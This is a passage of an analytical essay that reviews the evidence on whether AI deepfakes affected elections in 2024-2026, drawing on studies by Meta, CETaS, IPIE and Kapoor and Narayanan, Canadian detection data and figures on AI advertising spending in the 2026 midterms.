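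It is less clear who was behind it. Romanian officials pointed to Russia, but in December 2024 the investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced part of the TikTok promotion to a campaign paid for by the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, and that an online campaign's influence on voters is very hard to prove.

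The judges annulled the result because they held that the online campaign had made the contest unfair, a finding that did not require them to measure how many votes it had moved. AI may have helped run the campaign, but on the public evidence deepfakes did not affect this election in any of the four senses.

### Harris, Swift and the Russian videos

The most widely seen deepfake of the American general election was a mock campaign advertisement that Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber, posted in July 2024. In it, a clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label on X, which he owns, and his post passed 100 million views. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen. There is little sign that people took the video as real, and few listeners can have thought that Harris would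 describe herself in those words. Some may still have come to think less of her, as they might after any effective attack advertisement.

In August Trump posted images, several of them AI-made, suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. One showed Swift dressed as Uncle Sam. If the images affected votes at all, they may have helped Harris. Swift endorsed Harris on 10 September, and wrote that the false endorsement had convinced her to be open about her own choice. Her post sent about 406,000 visitors to the government's voter information site within 24 hours. She might well have endorsed Harris anyway, since she had endorsed Biden in 2020.

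Russian operations produced the videos that worried officials most, and several of the best known were staged. In one, an actress falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run. Another, released in late October, seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal votes for Trump. Local officials quickly pointed out that the envelopes and ballots were not genuine, and the FBI and other federal agencies attributed the video to Russia the next day. Both videos were cheap fakes, made with actors and props rather than AI, so they should not be counted as deepfakes.

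### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", argued that the dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because denials then sound more plausible. Warnings about deepfakes can therefore increase the dividend.

Mark Robinson tried to dismiss evidence against him as AI-generated in September 2024, while he was running for governor of North Carolina. CNN had reported that he wrote a series of offensive comments on a pornography forum years earlier, including one in which he called himself a "black NAZI". Robinson denied writing them. CNN had matched the account to him through his name, an email address he used elsewhere and details of his life. The comments dated from about 2008 to 2012, long before AI tools could have written them. For his denial to be true, someone would have had to plant them in old forum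 archives.

Robinson's excuse had some chance of working, because his scandal was entirely text. For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments in which they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician. Calling the story misinformation won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but mostly failed when there was video.

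He lost by almost 15 points. He was already well behind before CNN's report, and nobody knows how much worse he would have done if he had admitted writing the comments. His case fits none of the four meanings because there was no deepfake. Trump made a similar claim that August, saying AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally near Detroit. Thousands of people attended the rally, and other cameras filmed them.

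## What the post-election studies measured

Journalists and researchers pick out striking deepfakes, so the best-known cases don't show how common deepfakes were in 2024. After the elections, companies, fact-checkers and academics tried to count AI fakes more systematically. Some counted falsehoods that fact-checkers had rated, others incidents in the news, and others posts and views. None compared the votes of people who had seen a deepfake with those of similar people who had not.

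### AI's share of known falsehoods

Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation around 11 major elections, including those in the United States, India, Britain and Brazil. This is the most widely quoted figure, and it comes from Nick Clegg's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*. Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, thought any effect of generative AI had been "modest and limited in scope".

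The figure is a share of the items that fact-checkers chose to rate, so it leaves out any fakes they missed or had no time to check. It also gives every item equal weight, regardless of views. If one rated item in 200 were AI-made and drew as many views as the other 199 together, AI would account for 0.5% of the items and half of the views. As Clegg described it, the figure compares political AI content with misinformation of every kind, so AI's share of political misinformation alone may have been higher.

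Meta was judging its own platforms, and it also makes an AI image generator, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. Clegg wrote that the generator rejected 590,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, their running mates and President Biden in the month before the American vote. Many of those requests may have been jokes or repeats, and anyone Meta refused could try another company's tool. Clegg also wrote that fictitious videos linked to Russian operations appeared on X and Telegram rather than Meta's apps. Meta's figure would therefore hardly reflect them.

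Other organisations also found low shares, which makes it less likely that Meta's figure merely reflects its interests. Simon and Altay (2025) gathered several of these counts in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, though both had predicted in 2023 that effects would be small and so had a stake in the answer too. The counts included one from the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts and another from the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit that had catalogued about 700 viral falsehoods about the presidential race by the time it published *Track the trends*.

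| Falsehoods counted | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Misinformation that fact-checkers rated for Meta, 11 major elections | under 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Items that professional fact-checkers reviewed in Bangladesh | 1.9% |
| Viral falsehoods in the News Literacy Project's catalogue, US election | about 6% |

Kapoor and Narayanan, citing the News Literacy Project, report that cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content. If AI's share was 6%, cheap fakes made up about 42% of the catalogue, and roughly half was other material, such as false claims in plain text. The ratio compares how often people used each method to mislead voters, so it does not show that AI fakes were less persuasive than cheap fakes.

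### Counts of incidents

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, monitored published material about how people were using AI in the year's campaigns. In May 2024 it reported AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. The 112 included elections due later in 2024, which had produced little evidence by then, so the share for the whole period was probably higher.

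CETaS then studied the June and July elections. It confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and 11 in the French and European Parliament campaigns combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. Its November report found far more in the United States, though still a moderate amount, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

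Sam Stockwell, the lead researcher, told Parliament in January 2025 in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He thought this was mainly because influencers and politicians spread far more false statements without AI, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

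The 16 British cases include only content that someone noticed, confirmed as AI-made and judged to have gone viral, so they would not include a convincing fake that nobody recognised.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE 2025), a scientific body based in Switzerland, searched media reports from the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024 and found incidents involving generative AI in 80% of them. This share is much higher than CETaS's 19 out of 112, mostly because the panel used a broader definition. It counted every reported political use of generative AI, including ordinary campaigning, and a single report was enough for a country to count. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while 46% had no known source.

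The panel also classed 69% of the incidents as having a harmful role, but that figure reflects how the media portrayed them. Journalists have more reason to report a fake scandal than a translated leaflet. The panel cautioned that AI's effect on any particular election remains difficult to measure.

For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined what people had used AI for in each case in WIRED magazine's database of 2024 election incidents. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the others were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics. Candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, apparently to improve their material in 19 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters.

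They also estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, by hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. This is good evidence that the known fakes did not depend on AI, but weaker evidence about fakes made in bulk, since a few hundred dollars per item becomes expensive for anyone who wants thousands of fakes.

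Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries. A similar list that the German Marshall Fund began in September 2023 has 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan also coded for intent, so a chatbot that gives a voter wrong information about the election counts as non-deceptive even if the voter believes it.

### How the fakes spread

For its American report, CETaS commissioned an analysis of how three prominent deepfakes spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared the Harris parody all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans who had shared misleading content before, and none showed signs of being a bot. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Three of the ten most influential accounts that spread it belonged to news organisations and one to a fact-checker, and all four were reporting that it was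 fake.

CETaS concluded that such fakes more likely hardened existing views than won over undecided voters. The tracking supports this only in part, because it identified the people who shared the fakes and not everyone who saw them. CETaS also cites a survey in which 48% of Americans said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. People are poor judges of what persuaded them, so the survey is weak evidence of such an enormous effect. Simon and Altay note that studies of political messages find much larger effects when participants report how persuasive a message was than when researchers measure whether attitudes changed.

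*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) covered a larger set of American deepfakes. The researchers gathered 414 candidates from an academic database, fact-checkers and news alerts, then removed those that were no longer online, fell outside May to December 2024 or came from unsuitable sites. That left 231 deepfakes, of which 169 were images, 38 were videos and 24 were audio clips. The set probably overstates how much attention a typical deepfake received, because fact-checkers and journalists tend to notice fakes that are already popular.

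The researchers compared the deepfakes' publication dates with the dates of 21 major events and found that deepfakes tended to appear three or four days before an event. The correlations were weak, at 0.21 or less, and one burst of deepfakes in mid-August probably explains most of them. Of the 231 deepfakes, 149 appeared on six days in that period, including 50 on 18 August. The study dates the start of the Democratic convention to 21 August and Harris's acceptance of the nomination to 22 August, three and four days after that peak.

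The convention opened on 19 August, so the gap was shorter than the study implies. The convention may not have been the only cause of the burst, because Grok, the chatbot on X, gained an image generator with few restrictions on 13 August, the day before the burst began.

Deepfakes published in the week before an event averaged 34,193 likes, compared with 16,740 for other deepfakes. They also drew more views, shares and comments, but only the difference in likes was statistically significant. Before the Democratic convention, however, deepfakes drew fewer likes than at other times. The researchers had no comparison group of genuine posts, so they could not tell whether people became more interested in deepfakes or in politics generally.

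### Why the effects may have been small

Simon and Altay begin their explanation with how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, which had only a tiny effect on turnout. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

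If professional campaigns with large budgets achieve so little, an anonymous fake seems unlikely to do much better. AI can improve a video's quality, but people also judge a recording partly by who shares it, and AI can hardly make that person or outlet more trustworthy. Simon and Altay argue that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC has far more impact than a polished one shared by an ordinary user.

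However, advertisements are an imperfect guide to the effects of deepfakes. Viewers know that an advertisement is trying to persuade them, but they take a successful deepfake as evidence. The average effect of ordinary advertisements is also a poor basis for estimating the effect of a rare fake of a serious scandal in the last days of a race. Advertisements are more comparable to memes, parodies and flattering portraits of candidates, which were common uses of AI in 2024.

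Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the polls or turnout would show traces of it. In their view the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. A subtle effect can still decide a close election. Harris lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a combined 230,000 votes, and winning all three would have made her president. She would have won them if about 115,000 Trump voters, in the right proportions across the three states, had switched to her. That is 0.7% of everyone who voted there, a change too small for polls to detect reliably. There is no sign that deepfakes moved that many people, but the studies described above would not have shown it if they had.

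### What the counts could have missed

Private messages are the most obvious gap in the evidence, since researchers and fact-checkers can see little of what people send each other on WhatsApp. The best available data come from India, where Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard analysed 2 million WhatsApp messages. Simon and Altay report that fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral messages, or about 1%, contained AI-generated content. A South African study that included closed messaging platforms also found only a handful of AI fakes, most of them crude videos. These results make it less likely that many deepfakes spread unseen in private messages, at least in those two countries. They are weaker evidence about a fake sent to a few hundred voters in one district, which could matter locally without going viral.

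Deepfakes might also damage trust without changing any votes. CETaS found people who were unsure whether genuine election material was real. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. But the participants saw one short clip and the researchers did not follow up with them, so the loss of trust may have been brief. Simon and Altay also warn that exaggerated claims about AI's power could make voters less willing to accept election results.

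Deepfakes also harmed people they depicted. In evidence to Parliament, Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female British politicians, many of whom said it had distressed them, and warns that more cases could discourage women from standing. He also describes a candidate who received online abuse after people saw a photograph of him that looked edited and wrongly concluded that he did not exist. These harms matter even if deepfakes changed no results. Simon and Altay accept this, and argue that the focus on swayed elections has drawn attention away from the harassment of women and minorities.

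### The elections of 2025 and 2026

AI tools have improved since 2024, so the findings may not last. IFES, an organisation that supports elections around the world, argues in *Brave New Ballot* that the early evidence is no reason to relax, partly because of the volume of synthetic content.

The most detailed later evidence comes from Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days around the vote. Their detection software flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. They call all of these deepfakes, although about half were harmless or unrelated to politics. Many of the non-political images were simple logo edits or overlays.

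In a test on images from the same platforms, the software wrongly flagged 0.8% of real images and caught 77.9% of fakes. If it performed equally well on the whole collection, the true share was

(5.9 − 0.8) / (77.9 − 0.8) ≈ 6.6%

and about one flagged image in eight was real.

On X, the flagged posts made up 7.9% of the collection but drew 0.5% of the views, so the average flagged post received about a seventeenth as many views as the average other post with an image. Politically harmful ones accounted for 0.1% of views. Realistic fabrications were rarer but drew more views than most other political types. This exception is worrying because they are the fakes most likely to fool someone.

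This is stronger evidence than most of the 2024 counts, because the researchers examined ordinary posts instead of relying on fact-checkers or journalists to notice fakes, and because they measured views. But they studied only still images on three public platforms. They did not examine cloned voices, which several forecasters had feared most, or anything on TikTok, on Facebook or in private messages.

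CETaS's review of 2025, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), describes different dangers: financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, fakes that are harder to debunk, and efforts to plant false information in the data that chatbots use. Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, found in *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) that AI had increased the speed and scale at which such campaigns produce material. Both reviews show that misuse continued and changed form, but producing more material does not necessarily mean reaching more people.

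The biggest change has come in American political advertising. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had recorded $80 million of spending on such advertisements by early October 2026. After the midterm elections of 3 November, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so large partly because spending in 2024 was no more than about $62,000. About 90% of the 2026 advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

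Not every AI-generated advertisement is a deepfake. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, describes uses ranging from replacing stock footage to inventing a monologue for a Texas Senate candidate. In the count she reports, more than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

The spending shows that campaigns have adopted AI, but not that the advertisements changed votes. It does weaken Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution, because a campaign that buys advertising pays for distribution. The evidence that political advertisements persuade few people still applies, but most of it comes from advertisements that did not show opponents saying things they never said.
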